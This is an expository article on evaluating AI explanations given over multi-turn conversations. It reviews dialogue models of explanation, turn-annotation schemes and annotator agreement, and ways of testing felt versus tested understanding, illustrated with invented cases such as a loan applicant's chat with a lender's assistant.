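# Evaluating explanations that unfold over a conversation

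## Why an explanation given in conversation needs its own tests

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most XAI methods produce a finished explanation, such as a chart or a short text beside a prediction, and researchers have established ways of testing these. But people now talk or type to many AI systems and ask for explanations mid-conversation, where they can also interrupt, object or ask again. Tests designed for finished explanations miss much of this exchange.

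An accurate explanation can still fail in a conversation. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine Kimi, a second-year undergraduate preparing for an exam with an AI tutor. She gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times in one session, and each time the tutor gives her the same worked answer: subtract 3 from both sides, divide both sides by 2, so x = 4. The answer is correct (it fits an equation such as 2x + 3 = 11), but it does not address her mistake. Her arithmetic is fine, but she is misreading which term to isolate first. A human tutor would probably have noticed the pattern and asked her what she thought was going wrong.

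The tutor in this story is the explainer, the person or system that gives the explanation. Kimi is the listener, who receives it by speech or text; most papers use the term "explainee". The explanandum is the thing being explained, here the solution of the equation. A fixed explanation reaches the listener once, and the listener cannot question or change it. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) calls such explanations "one-shot, non-personalized and one-way". An explanation dialogue is a conversation of several turns meant to help the listener understand something, and a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one party. Kimi's tutor in effect delivers one fixed explanation three times, so the session only looks like a dialogue.

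What needs explaining can change during a conversation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) invents an exchange between a person and a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The person asks why the program labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The person then asks how the program arrived at eight, how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and why it did not choose octopus, which also has eight. Each question is about something different, so a fixed answer to the first would not have covered the others.

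### Three kinds of AI explanation, for one applicant

Three standard kinds of AI explanation recur in the experiments. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) applies all three to one applicant, Alex, who wants a higher credit limit. A neural network scores him on six facts about his finances, including his on-time payment rate and the number of loans he has held. He scores 31 out of 100 and needs at least 50 to be approved.

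Local feature importance gives each of the six features a number for how much it raised or lowered Alex's score. "Local" means that the numbers apply to his score and may not apply to anyone else's. A bar chart of them could show, for instance, that his payment record lowered his score more than any other feature did.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in Alex's data that would have changed the result. For example, he would have scored 50 if his payment record had been somewhat better and he had used less of his credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this format for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly because it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. They added that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one alone, since the person may be unable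 to make the smallest change.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the score the model would give Alex at each possible value of one feature, with the other five unchanged. The curve is *f*(*s*, *c*) plotted against *s*, where *f* is the model, *s* is a hypothetical value of the chosen feature and *c* is Alex's five other values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced these curves as an extension of the partial dependence plot, which shows only the average over many individuals and so hides people whose predictions change differently from that average.

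Each kind supports some conclusions and not others. The set of conclusions that an explanation can support is its explanation scope, and for Alex the scopes look like this:

| Question about Alex | Local feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on his score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current value of a given feature raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
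| Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased and the rest stayed the same? | No | No | Yes |
| What could he change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Xuan and colleagues put these questions to nine people without training in machine learning, who saw the explanations one at a time. They generally read the contents of an explanation correctly, but when it could not answer a question, they rarely noticed and worked out an answer anyway. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most for the score of 31. All nine tried to judge importance from the ICE curves, for example by picking the steepest, although a steep curve shows what would happen if the value changed, not how much the present value contributed. Nine interviews cannot establish how common such misreadings are, but they show that someone can read a chart correctly and still form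 an unsupported belief about the model. A follow-up question might reveal that belief, but a listener given a fixed explanation has nobody to ask.

### The usual test and what it leaves out

Researchers usually test a fixed explanation by showing it to people and then giving them a questionnaire or a task. They may compare the results with those of a group that saw a different explanation or none. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and grouped their measures into four categories: trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of the person and the AI system. A common measure of understanding is the simulation task, in which people predict the model's output for a given case. For example, someone who has studied the explanations for several credit applicants should be better at predicting the model's decision on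 a new one.

Few papers on explainable AI report testing their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The researchers could confirm such testing in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases for human testing included "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not "user study", which many authors would use. Still, as Suh and colleagues point out, even ten times as many papers would bring the share to only 7%. Many of the studies that did involve people asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation seemed explainable.

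An advantage of the show-and-measure design is that everyone in a group receives the same explanation, so a difference between groups is fairly easy to attribute to the explanation. In a conversation, each listener's questions help determine what they hear, so two people who use the same system may receive quite different explanations.

The design also leaves out everything that happens between showing the explanation and measuring the result. If a researcher gave the tutor's worked answer to a whole class, most of whom had only slipped in their arithmetic, the average result could look good. But the data would not capture what happened to Kimi, because nobody in such a study reads the explanation a third time after it has failed twice. Mathur and Desai make this criticism more generally. They argue that evaluations treat explanations as stimuli, and that even studies that follow people over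 time tend to track how their opinion of the explanations changes, not how any one explanation unfolds.

An evaluator can put the old test at the end of a conversation, which is roughly what Mindlin and colleagues do. Their participants predict a model's outputs before seeing any explanation, then choose questions in a chat window or read a static report, and finally predict again. This clearly improves on earlier work with dialogue systems, which they say relied mostly on users' own opinions. But the final score only shows whether listeners can predict the model, not which answer helped them learn to or where the others became confused.

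### From social process to chat window

The idea that explaining is something two people do together is older than today's chatbots. Miller traces it to the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argued that a causal explanation is a form of conversation. The explainer works out why something happened and then has to close a gap in another person's knowledge, so relevance to that person's question matters as much as truth. In the early 1990s, Cawsey built a system called EDGE that planned its explanations step by step, kept a record of what the user seemed to know, and handled an interruption as a small dialogue of its own. Moore and Paris built another that could recover when the user misunderstood. Evaluation lagged behind design even then, and Cawsey tried EDGE on a few people with no formal comparison.

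Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, gives a philosophical account of this idea, in which a successful explanation transfers understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. An argument, by contrast, aims to get somebody to accept a claim they doubt. Nobody doubts that cows can digest grass, so a statement about their enzymes and long digestive system explains the fact rather than arguing for it. In another of Walton's examples, Arlene shows Bob how the office photocopier works. Bob knows photocopiers in general but not the peculiarities of this one. Because he can tell her what puzzles him, such as how it makes two-sided copies from one-sided originals, she can fit her answers to what he doesn't understand.

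Under this definition, an explanation succeeds if it transfers understanding, so an evaluator cannot judge its success from the explainer's words alone and must also examine the listener. The listener's claim to have understood is weak evidence too, because confidence in one's own understanding can be highly misleading, as Walton warns. He called the theory a research programme and left open how to define understanding precisely, though he later wrote formal rules for explanation dialogues.

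Miller's survey, which first circulated in 2017, brought these ideas into explainable AI. It drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its four main findings was that explanations are social: explainers tailor them to what they think the listener already believes. Miller criticized most AI researchers for relying on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He also guessed that the dialogue systems of the 1990s had so few successors because they explained rules and logic programs, which people can follow step by step, whereas the new work had to simplify neural networks before it could explain them.

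*Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018) uses 398 transcripts to derive a model of how explanation dialogues proceed. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a working system for asking questions about a prediction model. A language model translates the user's question into a small query language, and the system runs the query on the prediction model and uses templates to turn the result into a reply. The system can look up the previous query, so a follow-up question can refer to "them" or "that group".

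Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard on a model that predicts diabetes. Among 45 healthcare workers, 91.8% of the answers given with TalkToModel were correct, against 66.1% with the dashboard. The workers also skipped fewer questions with TalkToModel; if skipped questions count as failures, the figures are about 79% and 49%. But participants could answer questions such as "Is glucose more important than age for this patient's prediction?" by asking the system and copying its reply. The study shows that conversation makes answers easier to find. It did not test what users could work out for themselves afterwards, or what happened when a reply confused them. Only 6 of more than 1,000 user messages were beyond the system's conversational abilities, and these were generally requests to elaborate, such as "more description".

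### The sequence of turns as the unit

Mathur and Desai conclude that evaluators have been examining the wrong unit and should evaluate the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined the explanation. In conversation, an explanation spreads over several turns, with other talk around it. The listener may cut it short or ask for it again in different words, and the explainer may have to notice that it has failed and repair it.

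Two more scenarios support the argument. Margaret, aged 72, has a health app that flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. When she asks what was worrying, the app replies that she had fatigue on five of the last seven days, an average blood pressure of 142/91 and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads the reply twice and does not mention it at her next appointment. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it answers that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those remarks influenced the recommendation or whether the system put together a plausible reason afterwards.

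The paper contains no experiment. Mathur and Desai call it a provocation, and they adapted its composite scenarios from earlier research. The scenarios illustrate failures but do not show how common the failures are or what causes them. Margaret's trouble might disappear if the app gave the same facts in plain words in a single message, and Mathur and Desai concede that the technical language may be part of the problem. Kimi's case is stronger, because the tutor could have learned which explanation she needed only from her earlier mistakes. Judging David's conversation by his satisfaction rating would count it as a success, even though it may have misled him.

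They argue that some failures are visible only to someone who looks at the whole exchange, and Kimi's story makes that plausible. They also make a bolder claim, that timing, tone and persona help determine whether an explanation works at all. A story is not enough to support that claim, and earlier experiments give reason for caution. Mindlin and colleagues cite evidence that interactive explanations can improve understanding while taking more time and reducing satisfaction. They also cite work in which explanations that adapted to the listener did not consistently beat ones that did not.

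Even on the modest claim, an evaluator must settle four things. The first is which turns count as the explanation. These might be only the tutor's worked answers, or Kimi's mistakes as well, or also the opening that poses the problem and the closing acknowledgement. *Rapport du Projet de Recherche TRAIMA* (2026), a French research report, includes both the opening and the closing. The second is what counts as understanding, since Kimi might be able to solve this equation, solve any equation like it, or say why one term has to go first. The third is what to compare the conversation with, such as a printed solution or the same tutor with follow-up questions switched off. The fourth is whether repairs worked. If the tutor had changed its approach on the third attempt and Kimi had then got the problem right, the evaluator would still need to show that the new explanation made the difference and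 not the extra practice.

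## Marking where the explanation is in a conversation

Before evaluators can score an explanation, they must decide which turns belong to it. Some researchers divide the conversation into phases, others check each contribution against rules about who may say what next, and others label every turn. These methods can identify different parts of the same conversation as the explanation, as a short invented example shows.

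A lender's chat assistant has told Dana that she won't get the loan she applied for. She asks, "Why did you turn down my loan?" (turn 1). The assistant answers, "Mainly because you're using 90% of your available credit. That lowered your score more than anything else" (turn 2). Dana says, "So I asked for too much" (turn 3). She has misread the answer, since the 90% refers to what she already owes, not to the loan she wanted. The assistant corrects her: "No, the amount was fine, and plenty of people who always pay on time get this result. The balances on your revolving credit are close to their limits" (turn 4). Dana asks what revolving credit is (turn 5), and the assistant tells her it is credit she can use again as she pays it back, like a credit card (turn 6). "Oh, so it's because my cards are nearly full," she says. "That was my sister's wedding, and it rained all day" (turn 7). The assistant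 says it is sorry about the rain and hopes they enjoyed the day anyway (turn 8).

### Cutting by sequence

*Rapport du Projet de Recherche TRAIMA* deals with French lessons in which teachers explain words and texts to a class. It defines an explanation as a sequence of three parts. The opening poses a problem, which establishes what is to be explained (the explanandum), the core resolves the problem, and in the closing the listener acknowledges or ratifies the explanation. The definition draws on Michael Baker, who in 1992 described explaining as an activity in which the parties negotiate and build knowledge together. On that view, the listener's question and acceptance are part of the explanation, along with the answer. Jean-Michel Adam similarly divided explanatory discourse into a question, an answer and a concluding evaluation, sometimes preceded by a description of the situation.

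In one transcribed example, which lasts 27 seconds, a teacher asks what it means that a character "portait beau" (roughly, that he cut a handsome figure). The teacher suggests that he is handsome by nature and by pose, pointing a thumb to one side for "nature" and an index finger to the other for "pose", and then asks whether this beauty is natural, "non?" A pupil says "oui", and the teacher moves on. This closing, a one-word reply to a leading question, shows that somebody accepted the explanation, but it is little evidence that the class could now use the phrase. A transcript of the words alone would also omit the gestures that distinguished nature from pose.

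In Dana's conversation, the opening is turn 1 and the core begins at turn 2, but the closing is harder to place. "So I asked for too much" looks like a closing, since she accepts the answer and draws a conclusion from it. An annotator who works forward through the transcript might close the explanation there and have to reopen it at turn 4. Someone who starts from the "Oh" in turn 7 would treat turns 2 to 6 as a single long core. The side question also makes turns 5 and 6 a small explanation of their own, so the "Oh" could close that one, the larger one or both.

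### Cutting by the rules of dialogue

A second tradition treats an explanation dialogue as a game with permitted moves. *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) describes Walton's formal system, in which a dialogue starts when the explainer states something that both parties accept and the listener asks for an explanation of it. The explainer must then attempt one or admit to having none. After an attempt, the listener acknowledges understanding or asks for more. *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011) adds conditions. For example, people may request an explanation only if they do not already have one, and every explanation must receive a reply that shows whether the listener understood.

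Walton added a shift to an examination dialogue, which tests whether a listener who claims to understand the explanation actually does. Bex and Walton also let a dissatisfied listener examine the explainer, probing the account for inconsistencies until it holds up or fails.

Nobody examines Dana's understanding, so by Walton's standard her conversation ends before anyone has established that the explanation succeeded. The assistant could have asked her which counted for more, the sum she wanted or the balances on her cards. Turn 3 happened to serve as a partial check, because Dana stated her conclusion and the assistant could see that it was wrong. If she had only said "I see", her misreading would probably have gone uncorrected.

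Arioua and Croitoru's own version keeps a list of what the listener has not yet understood. A request adds an item to the list, an acknowledgement removes it, and the dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end. They admit that an empty list does not guarantee understanding. Their rules also forbid the listener to take back an acknowledgement, which they concede may be too strict for someone with an illusion of understanding. Dana has this illusion at turn 3. If that turn counts as an acknowledgement, the list is empty before the correction begins.

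The side question in turn 5 is easier to place. Arioua and Croitoru let the listener ask about one part of an explanation, but they have statements in mind, and Dana is asking about a term. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, include a separate move for questions about terms. In their game for medical experts, a speaker can ask for an explanation of something they know to be true, a justification of something they don't accept, or a clarification of a term.

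#### When explaining turns into arguing

The line between explaining and justifying matters at turn 1 as well. If Dana accepts the decision and wants to know the reasons for it, she is asking for an explanation. If she thinks the lender got it wrong, she is using the same words to ask for an argument. Bex and Walton give the example of Allen, who says that some old warehouses are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable, and she could mean either that she doubts it or that she doesn't understand it. They suggest asking her which she meant. This works in a live conversation, but an annotator working from a transcript can't ask her.

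The answers can be just as ambiguous. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied how medical experts and lay people explained their judgements in conversation. They often supported a claim with premises but left one or more of them unstated. Turn 2 has this form because it cites Dana's use of credit but leaves her to infer that a low score led to the refusal.

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) based their rules on recorded conversations rather than a theory of how explaining should go. They used journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, question sessions on Reddit and supreme court transcripts. They labelled short pieces of text with codes such as "why question", "explainee affirmation" and "counter argument", grouped the codes, and used them to draw a diagram of permitted steps. A dialogue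 starts with a question or an unrequested explanation. The listener can affirm the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation, which can resume once the parties have settled the argument. Follow-up questions stay within the same dialogue, while a new topic ends it and may start another.

Madumal and colleagues found that in five of the six types of dialogue they collected, the most common last step was an explanation, not the listener's acknowledgement. The listener may have acknowledged something earlier, but an annotator who requires an acceptance at the end would still exclude many real explanations. They also found no examination stage, and they treat the listener's affirmation as its nearest equivalent. These findings describe what people usually do, so they don't show that asking a test question would be a waste of time.

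They then tried the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with an assistant that predicted the opponent's plans and explained its predictions in a chat window. In one exchange, an explanation turned into an argument. The assistant predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, the player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the assistant agreed. Of 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. But a hidden researcher wrote the assistant's messages and followed the protocol, so the assistant's side of each conversation fitted by design. The result mainly shows that the players rarely said something the protocol did not allow for. The five exceptions arose when conversational moves overlapped, as when a player asked a follow-up question and began to argue before getting an answer.

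### Labelling every turn

Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, did not look for the boundaries of an explanation at all. They took 65 dialogues from *5 Levels*, a video series by the magazine *Wired*. In each video an expert explains a topic such as blockchain, sleep or black holes to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. The 13 topics gave them 1,550 turns, 790 by explainers and 760 by listeners. Five freelance annotators each labelled every turn in three respects:

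| Aspect of the turn | Labels |
|---|---|
| Topic | Main topic; subtopic; related topic; none or other |
| Dialogue act (what the speaker does in the conversation) | Check question; what or how question; other question; confirming answer; disconfirming answer; other answer; agreeing statement; disagreeing statement; informing statement; other |
| Explanation move (what the turn does for the explanation) | Test understanding; test prior knowledge; provide explanation; request explanation; signal understanding; signal non-understanding; provide feedback; provide assessment; provide extra information; other |

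Each turn needs a label for each of the three aspects, because the same dialogue act can serve different purposes. A check question may test what the listener already knows, test whether an explanation has worked, or request a new one. The annotators could choose only one label per aspect, so if several seemed right, they picked the best fit.

Here is Dana's conversation under each method, with the explanation move standing for the three labels:

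| Turn | What happens | Phase of the sequence | Step in the protocol of Madumal and colleagues | Explanation move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks why | Opening | Opening question | Request explanation |
| 2 | Assistant cites her use of credit | Core | Explanation | Provide explanation |
| 3 | Dana misreads the answer | Closing, or still the core | Affirmation, or start of an argument | Signal understanding |
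| 4 | Assistant corrects and reassures her | Core | Further explanation, or counter-argument | Provide feedback, or provide explanation |
| 5 | Dana asks about a term | Core, or a new opening | Follow-up question | Request explanation |
| 6 | Assistant defines it | Core | Further explanation | Provide explanation |
| 7 | Dana names her cards, then mentions the wedding | Closing, then outside | Affirmation, then outside | Signal understanding, or provide explanation |
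| 8 | Assistant sympathizes | Outside | Outside | Other |

The explanation can run from turn 1 into the middle of turn 7 when marked by sequence or by protocol, but it consists of about three separate turns when marked by label. An evaluator judging the assistant's wording could work with the labelled turns, but one studying how the misreading arose and went away needs the whole stretch.

Turn 3 is hard to label with any of the three methods because none has a category for a listener who is confidently wrong. Dana doesn't say she is confused, so "signal non-understanding" fits poorly, and she isn't disputing anything either. The nearest categories are a closing, an affirmation and a signal of understanding. An evaluator who counted such marks would record a success where the explanation had failed. To notice the failure, the annotator has to compare what Dana concluded with what the assistant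 said, but none of the category names indicates that this comparison is needed.

### How far annotators agree

Some rows of the table could be labelled in more than one way. Suppose two annotators, Ann and Ben, each decide which of the eight turns provide an explanation. Ann picks turns 2, 4 and 6. Ben picks turns 2, 6 and 7, because he counts turn 4 as feedback on an error and turn 7 as an explanation by Dana. They agree on six of the eight turns, a rate of 0.75.

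Some of that agreement could be luck. Each of them says yes to three turns in eight, so if they had scattered their answers at random, they would both have said yes with a probability of 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. They would both have said no with a probability of 5/8 × 5/8 = 25/64. Together that makes 34/64, or about 0.53. The kappa statistic measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

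κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which compares every pair of annotators. For example, if three of five annotators choose one label for a turn and the other two choose another, four of the ten pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all turns and estimates chance agreement from how often the annotators used each label across all turns.

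Wachsmuth and Alshomary report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 for topics, 0.49 for dialogue acts and 0.43 for explanation moves. They call this moderate agreement, in line with similar subjective tasks. A rough calculation from their label counts suggests that two annotators would choose the same explanation move for a turn somewhat less than 60% of the time. They combined the five annotators' choices into one label per turn using a program that gives more weight to annotators who tend to agree with the others. The combined labels are probably more reliable than any one person's, but they don't show which turns were ambiguous.

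Disagreement of this size affects any score that an evaluator builds on the labels. Ann and Ben both count three explaining turns, but Ann credits all three to the assistant, while Ben credits one to Dana. A study of whether listeners learn more when they do some of the explaining would record zero explaining turns for Dana using Ann's labels and one using Ben's.

Random labelling errors make real relationships look weaker. For instance, if half the variation in a count came from labelling errors, a true correlation of 0.50 between that count and learning would show up as about 0.35. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can create a difference between systems that isn't there. This could happen if an annotator tended to label a friendly system's corrections as feedback and a curt system's as explanations. One safeguard is to recompute the final result separately with each annotator's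 labels and check whether the conclusion changes.

#### Predicting the labels automatically

Wachsmuth and Alshomary also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the labels. They trained it on conversations about 12 of the topics, tested it on those about the remaining one, and repeated this for all 13. They measured its performance by F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the turns that carry a label and rarely gives that label to other turns. They averaged the score over the labels, so a rare label counted as much as a common one. The best version, which also used the earlier turns and their predicted labels, scored 0.52 for topic labels, 0.47 for dialogue acts and 0.43 for explanation moves. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 0.17 for topic labels and 0.06 for dialogue acts.

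This version's scores on individual labels varied widely around the averages, with 0.84 on "provide explanation" but only 0.27 on "test understanding" and 0.21 on "signal non-understanding". The last two labels are among those an evaluator most needs, but they are rare. Listeners and explainers together signalled non-understanding in just 17 turns. Today's language models may well do better, but testing them on this corpus means scoring them against labels that people disagreed on.

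Other researchers have reused the scheme. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) applies it to 399 dialogues from Reddit and relates the labels to ratings of how well each dialogue went. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) predicts the labels automatically for dialogues in which a language model is the explainer, so prediction errors carry over into its counts.

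### What labelled turns can reveal

Despite these errors, the labels show how experts' explanations varied with the listener's level of knowledge, which would be hard to see by reading 65 transcripts. Informing statements rose from 34.0% of turns in conversations with children to 52.9% in those with colleagues, and turns on related topics rose from 8.4% to 30.9%. Feedback fell from 25.6% to 9.5%, and check questions also became rarer. Requests for an explanation were about equally common at every level. The same expert spoke to all five listeners on a topic, so differences between experts cannot account for these trends. However, each level has only 13 conversations, and the format of the series means that experts know in advance what sort of listener to expect.

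The counts also bear on Walton's examination stage. The experts tested their listeners' prior knowledge in 111 turns but tested their understanding in only 56, fewer than one per conversation. Listeners signalled understanding in 104 turns and non-understanding in 16. Non-understanding may be rare because the experts explained well, because people were reluctant to admit confusion on camera, or because the producers trimmed the videos, as they seem to have done a little. We cannot tell from the labels which of these reasons is right, because the labels only describe what people said.

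#### Questions and recall

To connect labels with learning, researchers need a separate test of the listener. Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues used one in *Explain with, rather than explain to* (2025), a study of 20 conversations between adults. In each pair, one person had learned beforehand about a dozen unusual tools, instruments, foods and animals, and then talked about them with someone who did not know them. The objects were in front of them for only part of the conversation. Afterwards, the listener saw pictures, heard names and judged whether each name matched its picture.

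The researchers sorted the listeners' questions into six types: an object's name or spelling, its purpose, facts about it, reassurance ("Really?"), how to proceed, and personal experience. Listeners asked an average of 29 questions, with a range of 9 to 73, and got an average of 80% of the test right.

Listeners who asked more questions about names while the object was in front of them tended to recall more names, with a rank correlation of 0.60. When the object was absent, the correlation was 0.35, which was not statistically significant. No other type of question correlated significantly with recall.

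The study leaves open whether listeners should ask more questions about names, or whether a system should encourage them to, because nobody assigned the questions. The people who asked many may have differed from the rest in other ways. Someone keen to do well, for example, might both ask for more names and try harder to remember them. The listeners also knew in advance that they would be tested on names, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prompted some of the questions. The explainers may have mattered too, since a patient one could invite more questions and also repeat the names more often.

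Fisher and colleagues argue that merely hearing a name more often cannot explain the better recall. Listeners asked about names just as often when the object was absent, but those questions were not associated with better recall. The argument is reasonable but rests on the difference between two uncertain correlations, 0.60 and 0.35. With 20 listeners, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, which includes 0.35. An experiment that randomly assigned who could ask questions would better measure their effect.

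The test also covered only names, so Dana might remember the term "revolving credit" and still believe that she had asked for too much money.

### Turns that are hard to place

An explanandum can change while the wording of the question stays the same. Walton uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "Adam", the question is why Adam, rather than somebody else, ate it. With the stress on "apple", it is why he ate the apple rather than something else, and with the stress on "eat", why he ate it rather than doing something else with it. Similarly, Dana might want to know why the lender refused *her* when it approved a colleague with the same salary, or why it *refused* her when it could have offered a smaller loan. Turn 2 would be a fair start on the first question but would barely address the second.

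Longer conversations usually shift topic. In the *5 Levels* videos, only about 6% of the dialogues stayed on the main topic throughout, leaving aside turns without a topic. The topic labels show when a turn has moved to a subtopic or a related topic, but not what now needs explaining, and the annotators agreed less on topic than on any other aspect. If Dana then asked why lenders care about card balances, one annotator might see a follow-up question and another the start of a new explanation. It helps to write the explanandum beside each stretch of the transcript, including the contrast the listener seems to have in mind ("why refused, and not offered less"), so that annotators who disagree about the boundaries can see whether they also disagree about the question.

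Listeners often supply explanations themselves. In Wachsmuth and Alshomary's corpus, they produced 270 of the turns labelled "provide explanation", about 40%. Some of these turns are side contributions, such as a child's answer when the expert asks what they already know. In turn 7, by contrast, Dana herself works out that her cards are the cause. Baker's view of explaining as joint construction would make this part of the explanation. Under Bex and Walton's rules it could not be an explanation, because a party may explain something only if the other cannot already explain it, and the assistant plainly can. The turn is good evidence that Dana has connected the refusal with her card balances, but an evaluator should not credit the assistant with a step that Dana took.

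Turn 4 both explains and reassures. If each turn gets only one label, the annotator has to choose, and later counts will leave out the other function. Allowing several labels would help. So would splitting the turn into smaller pieces, though annotators would then have to agree on where to split it. Even a careful split might not separate the two functions. "Plenty of people who always pay on time get this result" is comforting, but Dana also learns from it that paying on time does not guarantee approval. If she felt better and understood more after this turn, we could not tell from the transcript which part had helped, and removing the sentence in an experiment would remove some of the explanation along with the comfort.

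## Testing what the listener has understood

Dana thinks she knows why the lender refused her after turn 3 and again after turn 7, but she is largely right only the second time. If a researcher had asked her to rate her understanding from 1 to 7, she might have said 6 both times. Such a rating measures felt understanding, which many papers call subjective. Tested, or objective, understanding is what she can show on a question or task with a right answer.

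Listeners give both kinds of evidence during the conversation too. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish claims of understanding, such as "I see", from demonstrations, such as carrying out the right action or asking a follow-up question that depends on having understood. They cite research on dental training, where supervisors relied less on what students said than on how they moved to look into a patient's mouth. A student could claim to understand a procedure but move in a way that showed otherwise.

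"I see" is weak evidence of understanding, partly because people say it to be polite or to move the conversation along. It also doesn't show what they think they have understood, and a listener who says it sincerely can still be wrong.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how deeply they understand the way things work. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding of an item lower after trying to explain it than before. The overestimate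 was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read AI explanations. Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 online. They played private lenders on an invented website and saw 16 loan requests. Each request came with a model's estimate of the default risk, and shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered that estimate. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

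Chromik and colleagues list four likely causes of the illusion. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. Knowing the names of a system's parts can feel like knowing how the parts interact. It is also unclear when an explanation of something complex is complete, and most people have little practice at giving one. Dana risks the second of these after turn 6, when she has learned the term "revolving credit" and may mistake knowing it for understanding how the lender's model works. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone has explained the matter to them, as happens to every listener in an explanation dialogue.

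A fall in the ratings does not show how large the illusion was, because a hard test can lower the confidence even of someone who understood well. Researchers also need to compare the ratings with the test scores.

The illusion causes two problems specific to conversations. A listener who wrongly feels she has understood stops asking questions, and so may miss the explanation that might have corrected her. And an explainer who checks the listener's understanding may get worse ratings for it. Suppose the assistant had tested Dana's reading of its answer after turn 3. She would have answered wrongly, learned something, and perhaps rated her understanding at 5 instead of 6. Someone judging only by ratings would conclude that the check had made the conversation worse.

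Several experiments have found that people's ratings of explanations do not always match their test scores. Rong and colleagues cite one in which explanations that exposed a model's inner workings improved test scores but had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations people found easiest were the ones they read correctly but also used to draw conclusions about things left unstated, so a high rating for ease could accompany a confident misreading. In the online experiment by Xuan and colleagues, a chatbot raised test scores without significantly changing how easy people found the explanation.

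Even so, the field has relied heavily on ratings. In *Beyond one-shot explanations*, Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies of dialogue systems for explainable AI, selected from 1,339 records found by searching three databases in February 2023. Only one of the 15 used an objective test. People played a treasure-hunt game with a robot, and the researchers tested whether the robot's answers to "why" questions improved their performance. The researchers found no marked improvement, and fewer than a third of the players felt any need to ask. Even this test measured performance in the game rather than what the players understood about the robot. The other studies either reported no evaluation or used questionnaires, interviews or exploratory analyses, such as sorting the questions that users typed. None of the systems could check whether a dialogue had reached its goal.

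That count is nearly four years old, and objective tests have since become more common. They do not all test the same thing, however.

### Knowing why and being able to act

Buschmeier and colleagues divide understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something. Comprehension deepens from knowing simple facts to knowing how and why something works, while enabledness deepens from following routine steps to handling new situations. The border between shallow and deep understanding is not sharp, and how much depth a listener needs depends on her goal.

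One of their examples is a short computer program that prints the counting song "99 bottles". Someone with shallow comprehension knows what the program prints. Someone with deep comprehension sees how the falling count eventually stops the program, and may notice that it will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but correcting "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness. For Dana, the four combinations might look like this:

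| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | She knows that her card balances lowered her score more than anything else | She knows why balances near the limit count against someone who always pays on time |
| Enabledness | She can pay down the card that the assistant tells her to | She can work out which of several changes would get a new application approved, her own or her sister's |

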